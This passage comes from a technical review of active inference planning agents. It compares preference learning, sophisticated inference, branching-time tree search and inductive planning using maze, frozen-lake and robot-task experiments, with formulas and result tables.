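The square bracket equals 1 when ρ is positive and 0 otherwise, so the network learns to predict what comes next only from successes. The last term compares the preference network's state ŝ with the world model's state s, using a similarity score that is highest when the two point in the same direction. Training pulls the two together on successful steps and pushes them apart on failed ones, which is why the method is called contrastive.

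If an agent stays in a dead end until time runs out, the dead end gets the most negative rates of the episode. Counting visits would instead have made it the most preferred state. The rule is crude because it also penalises good states that come late in a failed episode.

The learned preferences can lead an agent around obstacles. The car in the valley is too weak to drive straight up to its goal, so it must first back away to gain speed. Nguyen and colleagues show images of the changing intermediate goals that the network generated for this task and for a robot arm pressing a button with a wall in the way.

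They compared R-AIF with DreamerV3, a leading reinforcement learning agent that also learns a world model, and with two earlier active inference agents. The table gives success rates for some of the tasks, averaged over four runs.

| Task | R-AIF | DreamerV3 | Better of the two earlier active inference agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car in a valley | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Pull a lever (Meta-World) | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
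| Push an object (Meta-World) | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Pick and place (Meta-World) | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Open a door (robosuite) | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Lift a block (robosuite) | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

R-AIF had a higher success rate than DreamerV3 on six of the 13 Meta-World tasks and tied on the other seven. Both agents had a success rate of 1.0 on six of the tied tasks, and DreamerV3 collected slightly more reward on four of those. R-AIF's advantage is therefore on the harder tasks, where an agent rarely succeeds by chance. The block-lifting result varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation as large as the average.

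Nguyen and colleagues describe collecting demonstrations only for R-AIF. Some of its lead may therefore come from the demonstrations themselves, which could help any agent, rather than from how it learns preferences.

Some of the same researchers used a fairer comparison in *Optimizing Neurorobot Policy under Limited Demonstration Data through Preference Regret* (Nguyen, Song and colleagues, April 2026). They gave their agent only five expert episodes and compared it with reinforcement learning agents that also used imitation learning. Their agent did better over a million training steps. Like R-AIF, it adds its own successes to the demonstrations, but it excludes failed episodes from preference learning instead of using them as negative examples. This removes the risk of penalising good states, but the agent no longer learns which states to avoid.

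The 2026 method also allows for several routes to the same goal. If half the demonstrations pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a network that predicts their average could steer the agent into it. Nguyen and colleagues therefore predict several preferred states at once, so each can specialise in one kind of route. They combine the predictions in a weighted average, which avoids the obstacle only if one route gets most of the weight.

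Their agent also scores its progress differently. It compares the reward it expects, r, with the reward it would expect in the preferred states, $r^p$, and subtracts the difference, which they call the preference regret:

$$R = r - (r^p - r) + \alpha H$$

H is the entropy of the predicted next state, and is given a small weight α (about 0.0003) to encourage some exploration. When only the goal brings a reward, the regret is zero until the preferred path reaches the goal, so the regret penalises the agent for arriving late but not for straying from the path. R-AIF's similarity score, by contrast, gives feedback at every step. The newer agent can still follow the path because its policy network receives the preferred state as an input.

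Both robot methods need someone to define success. If the test for success wrongly accepts a dead end, every visit there counts as a positive example, and the preference network learns to lead the robot back to it.

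## Searching further ahead

A designer can also leave the preferences as they are and have the agent plan over more steps. In the walled grid, a horizon of seven is enough even with preferences based on Manhattan distance. The amount of calculation limits how far ahead the agent can plan.

### Why the agent can't score every policy

An agent with |U| actions and a planning horizon of T steps has |U|^T policies. With five actions, each extra step multiplies the work by five, so a computer a thousand times faster would let the agent look only about four steps further.

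Memory use grows in the same way. Champion and colleagues explain that the standard method stores a separate belief about the state for every policy at every time step. With seven actions and a horizon of eight, that makes 46 million beliefs, each containing one probability per state. Policies that begin with the same actions could share their early beliefs in a tree. This would reduce the number of beliefs to 6.7 million, about a seventh as many, but each extra step would still multiply the tree's size by seven.

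Discarding improbable policies saves memory but not time if the agent must score every policy first. To save time, it has to abandon a bad policy before evaluating it in full. Sophisticated inference does this by cutting off improbable branches, and branching-time active inference does it by expanding only the branches that look most promising.

### Sophisticated inference

Friston and colleagues introduced sophisticated inference in 2020. It scores an action by its own cost plus the expected cost of what the agent would do afterwards. The name comes from economics, where sophistication means having beliefs about beliefs. The agent works out what it would believe after each possible observation and chooses its later actions accordingly. If b is the present belief, a is an action, and b′ is the belief after taking a and observing o, the score is

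$$G(a|b) = g(a|b) + E_o\Big[\sum_{a'} Q(a'|b')\,G(a'|b')\Big], \qquad Q(a'|b') \propto \exp(-G(a'|b'))$$

Here g is the risk plus the ambiguity of the next step. The calculation has four steps.

1. For each action, predict the next states and observations, and calculate g.
2. For each likely observation, update the belief as if the agent had already made that observation.
3. From each updated belief, score the next actions in the same way, and continue down to the planning horizon.
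4. Average the later scores, giving more weight to likelier observations and better actions, and add the result to g.

The search stops following a branch when the probability of an action or a predicted outcome falls below 1/16.

The T-shaped maze described earlier shows how the recursion helps. When visiting the cue carried a penalty of 1, the rat planning one move ahead stayed in the centre for all 32 trials. The cue's only benefit to that rat was information, and information about which of two arms holds the reward is worth at most ln 2, or about 0.69.

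Planning two moves ahead would not have been enough without the recursion. A fixed plan that begins with the cue must choose the next arm in advance, so reward and punishment cancel out on average. Lower scores are better, and this plan scores 1, or at least 0.31 after subtracting the information gain, while waiting scores 0. With the recursive score, the rat planning two moves ahead expected to go to whichever arm the cue indicated. This lowered the plan's average score to −0.8, so the rat visited the cue. Friston and colleagues did not test a rat that scored fixed two-move plans, so their experiment doesn't separate the effects of the recursion and the longer horizon.

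Planning further ahead was not always better. After the first couple of trials the reward was always on the left, so the rat no longer needed the cue. When checking the cue carried no penalty, the rat planning two moves ahead kept checking it until trial 16, while the rat planning one move ahead stopped at trial 10.

The barrier maze isolates the effect of the planning horizon better, because the rat already knew which cells gave a mild shock and had nothing to learn. The maze was an eight-by-eight grid. A safe cell had a cost of −1 and a shock a cost of 1, and the rat also preferred cells near the centre. At each of eight moves, it could step in one of four directions or stay put.

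With horizons of one and three, the rat stopped behind the barrier of shock cells, at the point closest to the centre. With a horizon of four, it took the shortest path, which sometimes led away from the centre. Because the rat replanned after every move, its horizon only had to reach far enough past the barrier to make leaving that point worthwhile.

This is clear evidence of a critical horizon, but it comes from one maze with a single deterministic run at each horizon. It is not evidence that the recursion helped, because when the map is known and the result of every move is certain, the best fixed sequence is as good as the best adaptive plan. A planner that took the best-scoring sequence should therefore have escaped at the same horizon.

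Friston and colleagues count about 10 billion possible paths for a horizon of four. They report that the search evaluated only several hundred, which took a few hundred milliseconds on a personal computer. The 10 billion figure includes every combination of five actions and 64 locations at each step, or (5 × 64)⁴. But in this maze an action leads to only one location, so there are just 625 action sequences, and a complete tree of them has 780 nodes below the root. Pruning therefore saved far less computation than the comparison suggests. It would save more where one action can have many outcomes, because the tree then branches on outcomes too.

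### When recursive planning maximises reward

Da Costa and colleagues proved that the recursive scheme can choose the same actions as backward induction, and so collect the highest possible expected reward over any finite horizon. The standard scheme has this guarantee only for a horizon of one step. Both results assume that the preferences encode the reward, that their precision grows without limit, that the agent knows the transition probabilities, and that its beliefs about the state are exact. The version by Friston and colleagues generally uses approximate beliefs to save computation, so how close it comes to the optimum depends on how accurate those beliefs are.

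The standard scheme falls short when outcomes depend on chance. *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* describes a short route on which an obstacle blocks either the left or the right passage. The agent sees which passage is open only after it enters the route. Suppose the open passage carries a penalty of 1, the blocked one 9, and a safe detour 3. The fixed plans "enter, then left" and "enter, then right" both have an average penalty of 5, so an agent using the standard scheme takes the detour. An agent using the recursive scheme plans to take whichever passage it sees is open, for a penalty of 1, so it enters. Replanning after each observation doesn't help the standard agent, because it never gets close enough to see the passages.

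Recursion guarantees the agent the best plan only within a given horizon, and doesn't determine whether that horizon is long enough. The rat with a horizon of three could choose the best plan for the next three steps each time it replanned and still never reach the centre.

The condition on precision also matters because, at an ordinary precision, the recursive formula includes the chance that the agent will sometimes choose badly later, which makes a long detour look worse. If both precisions are 1 in the walled grid and the search cuts no branches, the recursive planner needs a horizon of eight to leave the start, instead of seven. The standard scheme would still stay at the start with a horizon of eight, because it leaves only if the product of the precisions exceeds about 2.3.

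### Recursive planners in 2026

A July 2026 experiment in *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* separated the value of seeking information from the value of adapting to it. Its test environment, the Reactivity Maze, has five places in a ring. The goal is one of two places, and the agent doesn't know which. Visiting a cue reveals the goal but then moves the agent to a random place on the ring. An adjustable setting controls how reliably the agent moves. At the highest setting its moves always work, while at lower settings it may fall into a safe place that it can't leave.

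Ending in the safe place brings a reward of 0.33. With the knob at its highest setting, ending at the goal brings 1 and ending anywhere else on the ring brings −1. A fixed plan can't use the cue well because it sets the last move before the agent knows where it will land. That move reaches the goal one time in five, for an average reward of −0.6, so the safe place looks better. An agent that can choose the last move after landing gets the full reward of 1.

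Planners with no reward for information did not seek out the cue. Planners that had this reward but fixed their later actions in advance could not reliably reach the goal. Sophisticated inference solved the maze. So did a planner that used no tree search and instead inferred future states and actions together, so that each action could depend on the state before it. The advantage therefore comes from letting later actions depend on what happens, which does not require a tree search.

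Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for ρ-POMDPs*, applied recursive planning to tasks in which an agent can pay for tests before committing itself to an answer, as in medical screening. The score of a test is its price, minus the information gain, plus the average score of the best action afterwards:

$$G(\text{test}) = \text{price} - \text{information gain} + E_o\big[\min_a G(a|b')\big]$$

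Unlike the formula of Friston and colleagues, this one assumes that the agent will always take the best later action. On Tileworld, an eight-by-eight task, the planner succeeded 66.5% of the time, compared with 2.5% for a planner with the same horizon that valued only reward. The reward for information probably makes up for the short horizon here, because it can make a test look worthwhile even when the test's benefit is too far ahead for the agent to foresee.

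Cooper and Velasquez argue that the theory fixes the weight of the information gain at 1, so nobody has to tune it. But in their comparison of five environments, a weight of 0.5 earned the most reward in three, including Tileworld. The weight also depends on the units of reward, since doubling every reward and penalty has the same effect on the agent's choices as halving the weight. In the observe-then-commit tasks, the agent's actions don't change the hidden state before it commits, so results from those tasks are weak evidence about getting out of a dead end in a maze.

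### Growing the tree where it looks promising

Branching-time active inference, from 2021, adapts Monte Carlo tree search, a method that Go programs have used with great success. Each node of the tree stands for a sequence of actions and holds the agent's prediction of where that sequence leads. The agent grows the tree through planning iterations, each consisting of the same four operations.

1. **Select.** Starting from the present state, move to the child node with the highest value of the formula below, and repeat until reaching a node without children.
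2. **Expand.** Add a child to that node for every available action, and predict the resulting states and observations.
3. **Evaluate.** Calculate the cost of each new child, usually its expected free energy.
4. **Back-propagate.** Add the cost of the best new child to the running total of every node above it, and increase their visit counts by one.

The selection formula for a node J is

$$UCT_J = -\bar g_J + C_p\sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{n_J}}$$

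Here $\bar g_J$ is the node's average cost, $n_J$ is the number of times the search has selected it, and $n$ is the number of times the search has visited its parent. The first term favours nodes with a low average cost. The second is a bonus for nodes that the search has rarely selected, scaled by the constant $C_p$.

Suppose the search has visited a parent ten times, choosing a child with an average cost of 2 eight times and a child with an average cost of 3 twice. With $C_p$ at 2.4, the value Champion and colleagues used, the lower-cost child scores −2 + 1.29 = −0.71 and the higher-cost child scores −3 + 2.58 = −0.42. The search visits the higher-cost child next because its score is higher. If that visit leaves the child's average cost unchanged, the search then returns to the lower-cost child.

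When the planning iterations run out, the agent uses a softmax of the average costs to choose among the actions available now. It carries out the chosen action, makes a new observation and discards the old tree. The planning horizon depends on how the iterations are spread across the tree, so 20 iterations can take the search 20 steps down a single branch or only two or three steps down many.

Champion and colleagues' theoretical paper relates the tree to both older schemes. Passing costs down towards the ends of the branches gives each policy the same total as in standard active inference. Passing them up towards the present state is closer to sophisticated inference, because an action's score then depends on what could follow it. The match is not exact, because the selection formula uses an average over visits rather than the total cost of one path.

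### Two paths that look alike

Champion and colleagues designed the deep reward environment to test how far ahead a planner can look. The agent first chooses among seven actions. Five lead immediately to states that are unpleasant and stay so. The other two begin paths that look equally good, and at each step only one of the seven actions keeps the agent on the path. Everything after the end of the shorter path is unpleasant, while everything after the end of the longer one is pleasant.

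The agent can tell the paths apart only if it looks one step beyond the end of the shorter one. The standard method and the tree search were compared on a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory.

| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the trap path | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Length of the good path | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| Horizon needed to see the trap | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Policies at that horizon | 343 | 16,807 | 5,764,801 |
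| Standard method, running time | 14.8 seconds | 1,177 seconds | Ran out of memory |
| Tree search, planning iterations | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Tree search, running time | 0.11 seconds | 0.19 seconds | 0.84 seconds |

The standard method found the good path in the easy and medium versions. With the numbers of iterations in the table, the tree search found it in all 100 runs of every version. Because one program was in Matlab and the other in C++, the growth in running time is a fairer comparison than the times themselves. From the easy to the medium version, the standard method's time increased about 80-fold, while the tree search's nearly doubled.

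In the hard version, the tree search chose the good path in 50% of runs with 10 iterations, 49% with 15 and 100% with 20. The search does no better than chance until it reaches the eighth step, because both paths have the same cost at every earlier step.

A rough count explains why 20 iterations were enough. The search uses one iteration to expand the starting state, then divides the rest between two paths that look equally good. Following both to the end of the trap path takes 1 + 7 + 7 = 15 iterations in the hard version, nine in the medium and five in the easy. Fifteen would be enough only if the search never expanded a bad branch, which is unlikely because it gives a bonus to neglected nodes. Champion and colleagues tested iteration counts from ten upward in steps of five, so the easy version may need fewer than ten.

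Building the complete tree to a depth of eight would take 960,800 expansions. The search needed only 20 because the five actions that look bad at each step really are bad. Champion and colleagues compare this to chess positions in which a player has dozens of legal moves but only one that doesn't lose. They present the environment as an example of where their method should do well. When an agent is in a local minimum, however, the moves that look bad include the one that leads out.

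### When pruning hides the way out

A longer horizon doesn't help if the search has already discarded the route to the exit. Whether this happens in sophisticated inference depends on the probability the agent gives the first few moves before it knows where they lead. Suppose the agent in the walled grid applies the 1/16 threshold (6.25%) to action probabilities based only on immediate scores, with both precisions at 1. At the start, moving up has a probability of 8.4%, so the search follows it to (0,1). From there, moving up again has a probability of only 6.0%, so the search cuts it, and the agent never discovers that the route leads to the exit, however long its horizon.

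A threshold of 1/17 would have kept the route, as would a precision below about 0.98. At a precision of 3, the second move has a probability of 0.2%, so the threshold would have to be even lower. A high precision makes the search more likely to discard a good plan, although it helps the agent act on one once it has found it. In the barrier maze, the search must have kept the way out, since the rat with a horizon of four found it.

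Giving the agent a preference for the goal alone avoids the problem in the walled grid. The agent then prefers all cells other than the exit equally, so away from the exit each of the five actions has a probability of 20% and the search keeps them all. But because the search prunes almost nothing, it saves almost no computation. The effect of a fixed threshold also depends on the number of actions. With more than 16 equally good actions, each has a probability below 1/16, so the search would prune them all.

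Cutting improbable outcomes from the search can lead an agent into a trap as well as keep it in one. If a shortcut has a 5% chance of dropping the agent into a pit with no way out, the search doesn't look past that outcome. The score can include the penalty for landing in the pit, but it leaves out the penalties for every later step spent there.

Da Costa and colleagues describe a different rule, which adds up a plan's score step by step and drops the plan if the running total rises well above the lowest score found so far. This is safe if the lowest score belongs to a complete plan and no later step can reduce the total. In the walled grid at a horizon of seven, staying has a score of 14. The running total for leaving never exceeds 13, so the agent keeps that plan. If the agent compared plans after the same number of steps, leaving's total would be 4 higher than staying's after three or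 four steps, and any tolerance smaller than that would eliminate the only way out. Rewards for learning about the model also make the rule unsafe, because they can lower a plan's total at a later step.

The tree search never rules out a branch permanently, because the bonus for a neglected node keeps growing, though very slowly. Suppose a parent has two children whose average costs differ by the precision of the preferences, and the search has visited the worse child once. With $C_p$ at 2.4, the search returns to that child after four visits to the parent if the precision is 1, after 17 if it is 3, and after about 35 million if it is 10, which in practice cuts the branch. A designer who makes the preferences more precise should therefore increase $C_p$ in proportion.

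## Better preferences against deeper search in mazes and frozen lakes

A designer whose agent is stuck can improve its preferences or let it search deeper. Champion, Bowman and Grześ (2022) tried both on the same maze, using branching-time active inference. They first released the experiments in 2021, and no later study appears to have repeated them.

### Maze B

The agent in these mazes has the same five actions as in the walled grid and observes only its Manhattan distance from the exit. Under its preferences, each extra unit of distance adds the same penalty. In maze B, the agent starts in a local minimum. Champion and colleagues ran each setting 100 times, and a run ended when the agent reached the exit or after 20 moves.

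At first, the agent had preferences over observations alone and scored its plans by expected free energy. It never left the start with 10 or 15 planning iterations, but reached the exit in every run with 20.

Champion and colleagues then added preferences over states, marking each cell as very, moderately or hardly desirable. Their version of expected free energy does not include state preferences, so they switched to the combined cost, which adds a divergence for observations to one for states. Because either change could have explained an improvement, they also ran the combined cost with uniform state preferences as a control.

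The table gives the share of runs in which the agent reached the exit, with the average running time.

| Planning iterations | Expected free energy | Combined cost, uniform state preferences | Combined cost, hand-made state preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% (0.70 s) | 0% (0.68 s) | 0% (0.75 s) |
| 15 | 0% (1.03 s) | 0% (0.98 s) | 100% (0.18 s) |
| 20 | 100% (0.23 s) | 100% (0.22 s) | 100% (0.29 s) |

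The combined cost made no difference by itself, so the state preferences must account for the success at 15 iterations. Better preferences had a measured benefit only at this one setting in one maze. Since the iterations went up in steps of five, the agent without state preferences may have needed 16 to 20 iterations and the agent with them 11 to 15, so the saving could be anywhere from one to nine iterations.

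With the hand-made preferences, the agent needed less search, but it still needed some, as the failure at 10 iterations shows. Penalising the start of the walled grid had a similar effect.

Maze B was probably very small. A failed run at 15 iterations took 0.98 seconds for 20 moves, or about 0.05 seconds per move, so a successful run of 0.18 seconds lasted about four moves. (The same calculation gives about nine moves for maze A, where the agent starts at a distance of nine.) If the path out of maze B was four moves long, the readings along it must have been 2, 3, 2, 1 and 0, because no other sequence of that length starts in a local minimum. Over four steps, the total penalty would then be 6 for leaving and 8 for staying, while over three steps it would be 6 for both. The critical horizon would be four, and an exhaustive planner would have to compare only 625 action sequences.

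Every entry in the table is 0% or 100%, which suggests that chance had little influence. The planner calculates a score for each branch instead of estimating it from random simulations. If the softmax used to choose actions is also sharp, the 100 runs would be nearly identical.

The agent solved mazes A and C in every run at 10, 15 and 20 iterations, with either cost and without state preferences. Maze A also contains a local minimum, but the agent doesn't start in it. Because the agent never failed, neither maze could show a benefit from better preferences. Going from 10 iterations to 20 only increased the running time, from 0.31 to 0.57 seconds in maze A and from 0.50 to 0.92 seconds in maze C.

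### Two frozen lakes

The frozen-lake experiments tested only deeper search. Each lake has more than 100 cells of ice or holes, with a frisbee in one of them. The agent observes its own location and can move in four directions. Stepping on a hole brings a reward of −1. On any other cell, the reward is between 0 and 1 and rises in equal steps as the Manhattan distance to the frisbee falls. The agent can walk out of these holes, unlike the one in the three-by-three lake described earlier. Each run lasted 30 moves.

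On the first lake, the agent got stuck in a local minimum in every run at 10 and 15 planning iterations, but reached the frisbee in every run at 20. On the second, it failed at 30 and 40 and succeeded at 50. The number of iterations an agent needs therefore depends heavily on the layout, and can't be predicted from the 20 that were enough in maze B.

Champion and colleagues compared their planner with POMCP, a widely used method for large problems with hidden states. According to *Active Inference Tree Search in Large POMDPs* (Maisto, Gregoretti and colleagues, 2021), POMCP chooses branches much as the active inference planner does, but it estimates the value of a new branch by simulating random actions from that point. It also represents its belief as a collection of sampled states instead of a full table of probabilities.

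The table shows the results on the first lake.

| Planner | Planning iterations | Runs that reached the frisbee | Time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active inference | 10 | 0% | 7.0 s |
| Active inference | 15 | 0% | 7.8 s |
| Active inference | 20 | 100% | 7.9 s |
| POMCP | 100 | 52% | 3.9 s |
| POMCP | 500 | 89% | 20.6 s |
| POMCP | 1,000 | 97% | 40.4 s |
| POMCP | 2,000 | 93% | 83.2 s |

The active inference planner reached a 100% success rate in about a fifth of the time POMCP needed for its best result. With less time, POMCP did better. The active inference planner always failed with 15 iterations, which took 7.8 seconds, while POMCP succeeded in about half its runs in half that time. POMCP's success rate rises gradually because its simulations are random, so some runs find the way early. The small drop at 2,000 iterations could easily be chance if each figure comes from 100 runs.

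At their most successful settings, the active inference planner took about ten times as long per iteration as POMCP, so the two planners shouldn't be compared by iteration count.

### A missed goal that was not a planning failure

On the second lake, POMCP stopped where a hole separated it from the frisbee, while the active inference planner took a long way round and reached the frisbee. The two still collected almost the same reward.

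The same thing can happen in the walled grid, where staying is the better plan in a short episode because the agent would have too little time at the exit to make up for the detour.

Which planner did better therefore depended on episode length. According to Champion and colleagues, the two did equally well in episodes of up to 15 moves, the active inference planner led from 16 to 23, and POMCP led from 24 to 32. They then write that the active inference planner leads in episodes of more than 23 moves, which contradicts the lead they reported for POMCP. The journal version has the same sentence.

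They almost certainly meant more than 32. In their next sentence, they call POMCP's path slightly suboptimal in the long run, which makes sense only if the active inference planner ends up ahead. The rewards also lead to this result, because an agent at the frisbee collects the maximum on every move and an agent anywhere else collects less. Once the active inference planner reaches the frisbee, it must eventually overtake POMCP and stay ahead.

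The runs lasted 30 moves, and at that length POMCP was slightly ahead on reward even though it missed the goal. It would have counted as a failure if judged only on reaching the goal. The fault, if there was one, was in the reward, which was almost as high for standing near the frisbee as for reaching it.

Raising the reward at the frisbee would give POMCP a reason to go there, but Champion and colleagues point out that the agent would then cross the hole and accept the penalty. If the hole stands for something the designer really wants to avoid, its penalty has to rise too.

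### A procedure for judging a claimed fix

These experiments suggest a procedure for testing whether new preferences, or a new planner, really help agents out of local minima.

1. Solve each maze exactly, for the preferences and episode length in use. Set aside the mazes where staying put is the best plan, and those that the old agent already solves.
2. Run the old and new agents on the same mazes. If the fix requires several changes, add a version of the agent for each change.
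3. Raise the number of planning iterations one at a time, and record the smallest number from which the agent gets out reliably.
4. Use many mazes that played no part in designing the fix.
5. Record the computing time, including any time spent on tuning or on calculating the preferences.

Maisto and colleagues tested planners on a row of choices where the agent can stop for a reward now or continue to a better one at the end. With ten choices, stopping at the first gives a reward of 0.9, each later stop gives less, and reaching the end gives 1. They ran each planner 1,000 times, with 5,000 simulations per run. UCT, a standard tree search that relies on random simulations, tended to stop at the first choices. Their active inference tree search reached the end, but its performance declined when they lengthened the row to 100 and 1,000 choices.

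This result may not be a success for active inference, because UCT may have been right to stop. The experiment used a discount factor of 0.95, which makes each reward worth 5% less for every step of delay. If UCT applied that discount to its rewards, the final reward would be worth only 0.63 at the first choice, compared with 0.9 for stopping, so stopping would be the better choice. Random simulation does handicap UCT here, since a run of random choices reaches the end of the ten-step version only about once in 1,000 tries. An exact solution with the same discount would show whether UCT fell into a trap or found the best plan.

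Testing each change separately is worthwhile even when the final agent clearly works. In June 2026, Nuijten and colleagues tested agents on a frozen lake whose layout the agents didn't know. The agents could use a move to scan, which made all later observations much more reliable. The experimenters started with a planner that maximised expected reward, then added the term that turns this into minimising risk, and finally the terms that assign value to observations. They ran 1,000 episodes for each version and reported 95% confidence intervals.

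| Version of the planner | Success on the frozen lake | Success in Wumpus World |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 54.5% (51.4–57.6) | 5.5% (4.1–6.9) |
| Risk | 50.0% (46.9–53.1) | 24.0% (21.4–26.6) |
| Full expected free energy | 95.9% (94.7–97.1) | 40.7% (37.7–43.7) |

Wumpus World is another grid task, with pits and a monster that the agent can detect only from neighbouring cells. Adding the risk term had no clear effect on the lake but more than quadrupled the success rate in Wumpus World, because the agent sometimes slips there and the term matters only when the results of moves are uncertain. Testing in only one environment, or testing only the first and last versions, would have hidden this difference, and someone who tested only on the lake might have discarded the term.

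This experiment also has a weakness, because Nuijten and colleagues separately chose, for each method and environment, a setting that stabilises the calculation. It would be stricter to choose such settings on one group of layouts and report results on another.

### How much 100 successful runs prove

Suppose an agent fails in a fraction p of runs on a particular maze. If the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in 100 runs is (1 − p)^100. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

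$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/100} \approx 0.03$$

With 95% confidence, 100 successes in 100 runs put the failure rate below about 3% for maze B at that setting. These runs give no information about how the agent would do in a different maze, and even a million runs of maze B would only lower the 3% bound.

Estimating how often the agent would fail in other mazes requires counting mazes instead of runs. With 20 planning iterations, the agent of Champion and colleagues solved all three mazes they tested. Even if they had drawn the three at random from a large collection, the same formula with 3 in place of 100 would give an upper limit of 63% on the share of that collection in which the agent fails. Lowering the limit below 10% would take 29 randomly drawn mazes without a failure, and lowering it below 3% would take 99.

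Showing that one agent is better than another can take fewer mazes if both run on the same ones. Only mazes where one agent succeeds and the other fails help to decide between them. If the fix does nothing, each of these mazes is equally likely to favour either agent, so the probability that they all favour the same one is 6% for five mazes and 3% for six. In the experiments of Champion and colleagues, maze B at 15 iterations was the only case where one agent succeeded and the other failed.

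Hand-made preferences are also a problem because a designer who draws them separately for 99 mazes will probably solve each maze in the process. A better test would use a rule that anyone could apply without studying the maze, such as adding a fixed penalty to every cell that has no better neighbour. If the rule works on new mazes, its success can't come from a route the designer built in.

The time limit on each run also affects the success rate. Paul and colleagues, whose agents learned their preferences from rewards, allowed 10,000 moves per run in a grid with only 50 open cells. An agent wandering at random would nearly always reach the goal within that limit, but would often fail within the 20-move limit of maze B. When the limit is generous, the number of moves is therefore a better measure than the success rate.

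### Counting the cost

The choice of program can affect computing time more than either better preferences or deeper search. Champion, Grześ and Bowman (2021), in *Branching Time Active Inference with Bayesian Filtering*, kept the tree search but changed how the agent calculates its beliefs. The original method passes messages back and forth until the beliefs settle. The new one predicts the next state in a single forward calculation and corrects the prediction when an observation arrives.

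They tested the two versions on the deep reward environment, where a trap path and a good path look alike at first. Both reached the goal in all 100 trials at every setting, but the new version was on average 69 times faster. With 25 planning iterations, one set of trials took 2.3 seconds instead of more than four minutes. A difference that large would outweigh the fivefold advantage over POMCP on the first lake, so the POMCP comparison is better evidence about the programs than about the ideas behind them.

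Another experiment by Champion and colleagues shows why time should be reported alongside the success rate. The agent had to move a shape across an image to the correct bottom corner, and it saw the shape's position only in blocks of pixels. The score was the total reward, rescaled so that 100% meant always reaching exactly the right place.

| Planning iterations | Blocks of 8 by 8 pixels | Blocks of 4 by 4 pixels |
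|---|---|---|
| 10 | 81.3% (0.86 s) | 85.9% (3.96 s) |
| 25 | 84.6% (0.86 s) | 93.3% (3.71 s) |
| 50 | 88.5% (1.29 s) | 96.9% (5.11 s) |

Smaller blocks gave a better score at every number of iterations. An agent with large blocks and 50 iterations still scored higher than one with small blocks and 10, in a third of the time. But only smaller blocks could correct some of the errors. With large blocks, a shape seven pixels from the corner looks as if it is already in the corner, so the agent moves it down too early however far ahead it plans. This experiment varied block size and the number of iterations together over several settings. The maze experiment would have needed to do the same with preferences and search to compare them properly.

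*Hierarchical Active Inference using Successor Representations* (April 2026) reports that, in a U-shaped maze, an agent planning over regions needed four planning steps to reach the goal, while one planning over single states needed 135. A step between regions covers many moves, so taking 34 times fewer steps does not mean using 34 times less computing time. The region planner also has to learn the regions first.

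### What later experiments add

The group that built the maze B agent has not rerun that maze in its later work on the planner. The Bayesian filtering paper used only the deep reward environment, and *Multi-Modal and Multi-Factor Branching Time Active Inference* (2022) compared three versions of the planner only on the task of moving shapes. The versions also choose actions differently. The original samples from a softmax of the average costs, the second takes the action with the lowest average cost, and the third takes the action the search visited most often. The settings for the first two also differ in the precision of the preferences, which affects how readily the tree search returns to a branch that looks bad. Rerunning maze B with the newest program would therefore change several things at once.

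All the agents in the later experiment by Torresan and colleagues had the same planning horizon, so the experiment can't show whether better preferences make up for a shorter search.

*Supervised structure learning* (2023) tested agents that planned from one to five moves ahead on problems of varying difficulty. On four-move problems, agents planning two moves ahead succeeded about 40% of the time, those planning four ahead about 85%, and those planning five ahead always. The agents therefore needed to look one move beyond the solution to be fully reliable. The walled grid has the same one-move margin when the preferences use Manhattan distance, although the cause may be different.

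The choice of remedy matters more in larger mazes. In the U-shaped maze, the agent that planned over single states eventually learned to reach the goal, but more slowly and less consistently than the region planner. In the largest maze of that study, it failed because the differences in value between neighbouring cells were too small for it to follow. Neither maze B nor the frozen lakes were designed to reveal this problem.

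## Planning backwards from the goal

A forward search can miss the way out of a trap because the first moves look bad. If the agent has a map, it can instead search backwards from the goal, work out which states lead there, and avoid moves to any others.

### Marking the states that lead to the goal

Friston, Salvatori and colleagues (2023), in *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour*, call this inductive planning. It has four steps.

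1. Mark the goal state.
2. Mark every state from which one action can lead to a marked state. A move counts as possible if its probability is above a small threshold, ε.
3. Repeat the second step until the agent's current state has a mark. The number of rounds is the length of the shortest path to the goal.
4. Go back to the marks as they stood one round earlier, and give a high cost to any next state that had no mark at that point.

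The agent adds the average of this cost, H, to the expected free energy of each action:

$$P(a) \propto \exp(-G(a) - H(a))$$

Suppose an agent at S can move to A or D. From A it can go to B, and from B to the goal. It can also stay where it is or turn back, but it cannot leave D. The designer has based the preferences on how much each state looks like the goal, and D looks more like it than S, A or B do. The penalties are 2 for S, 3 for A, 2 for B, 1 for D and 0 for the goal.

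| Round | States with a mark |
|---|---|
| 0 | Goal |
| 1 | Goal, B |
| 2 | Goal, B, A |
| 3 | Goal, B, A, S |

The marks reach S in round 3, so the agent must next move to a state marked by round 2. If the penalty for other states is 20, moving to A scores 3, moving to D scores 21 and staying scores 22. The agent chooses the lowest score and moves to A, then B, then the goal. Without the penalty, an agent planning one step ahead would have moved to D and never got out.

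The round in which a state is first marked equals its walking distance from the goal. The agent therefore works out the distances a designer would need for walking-distance preferences, and it can recalculate them whenever the goal changes. The calculation is fast because each entry is either true or false.

### How an intended state differs from a preferred outcome

Friston and colleagues call the goal in this method an intended state, which is a hidden state the agent expects to end up in, whatever path it takes. Prior preferences over outcomes, by contrast, apply to what the agent observes at every step.

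In the walled grid with six moves left, Manhattan-distance preferences favour staying at the start. If the agent's intended state were the exit and the penalty for leaving the path were large, the intended state would override these preferences and the agent would walk to the exit. The preferences still matter when several moves lie on equally short paths, because expected free energy then decides between them.

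A designer can name several intended states, and the agent heads for the nearest. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* describes a softer version, in which a higher level of the agent's model supplies a probability distribution over the final state. The agent then infers actions that should make its final state match that distribution.

### The Tower of Hanoi, a maze and Pong

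Friston and colleagues tested inductive planning on a version of the Tower of Hanoi with four coloured balls on three towers. The agent moves one ball at a time until the balls match a target arrangement. There are 360 possible arrangements.

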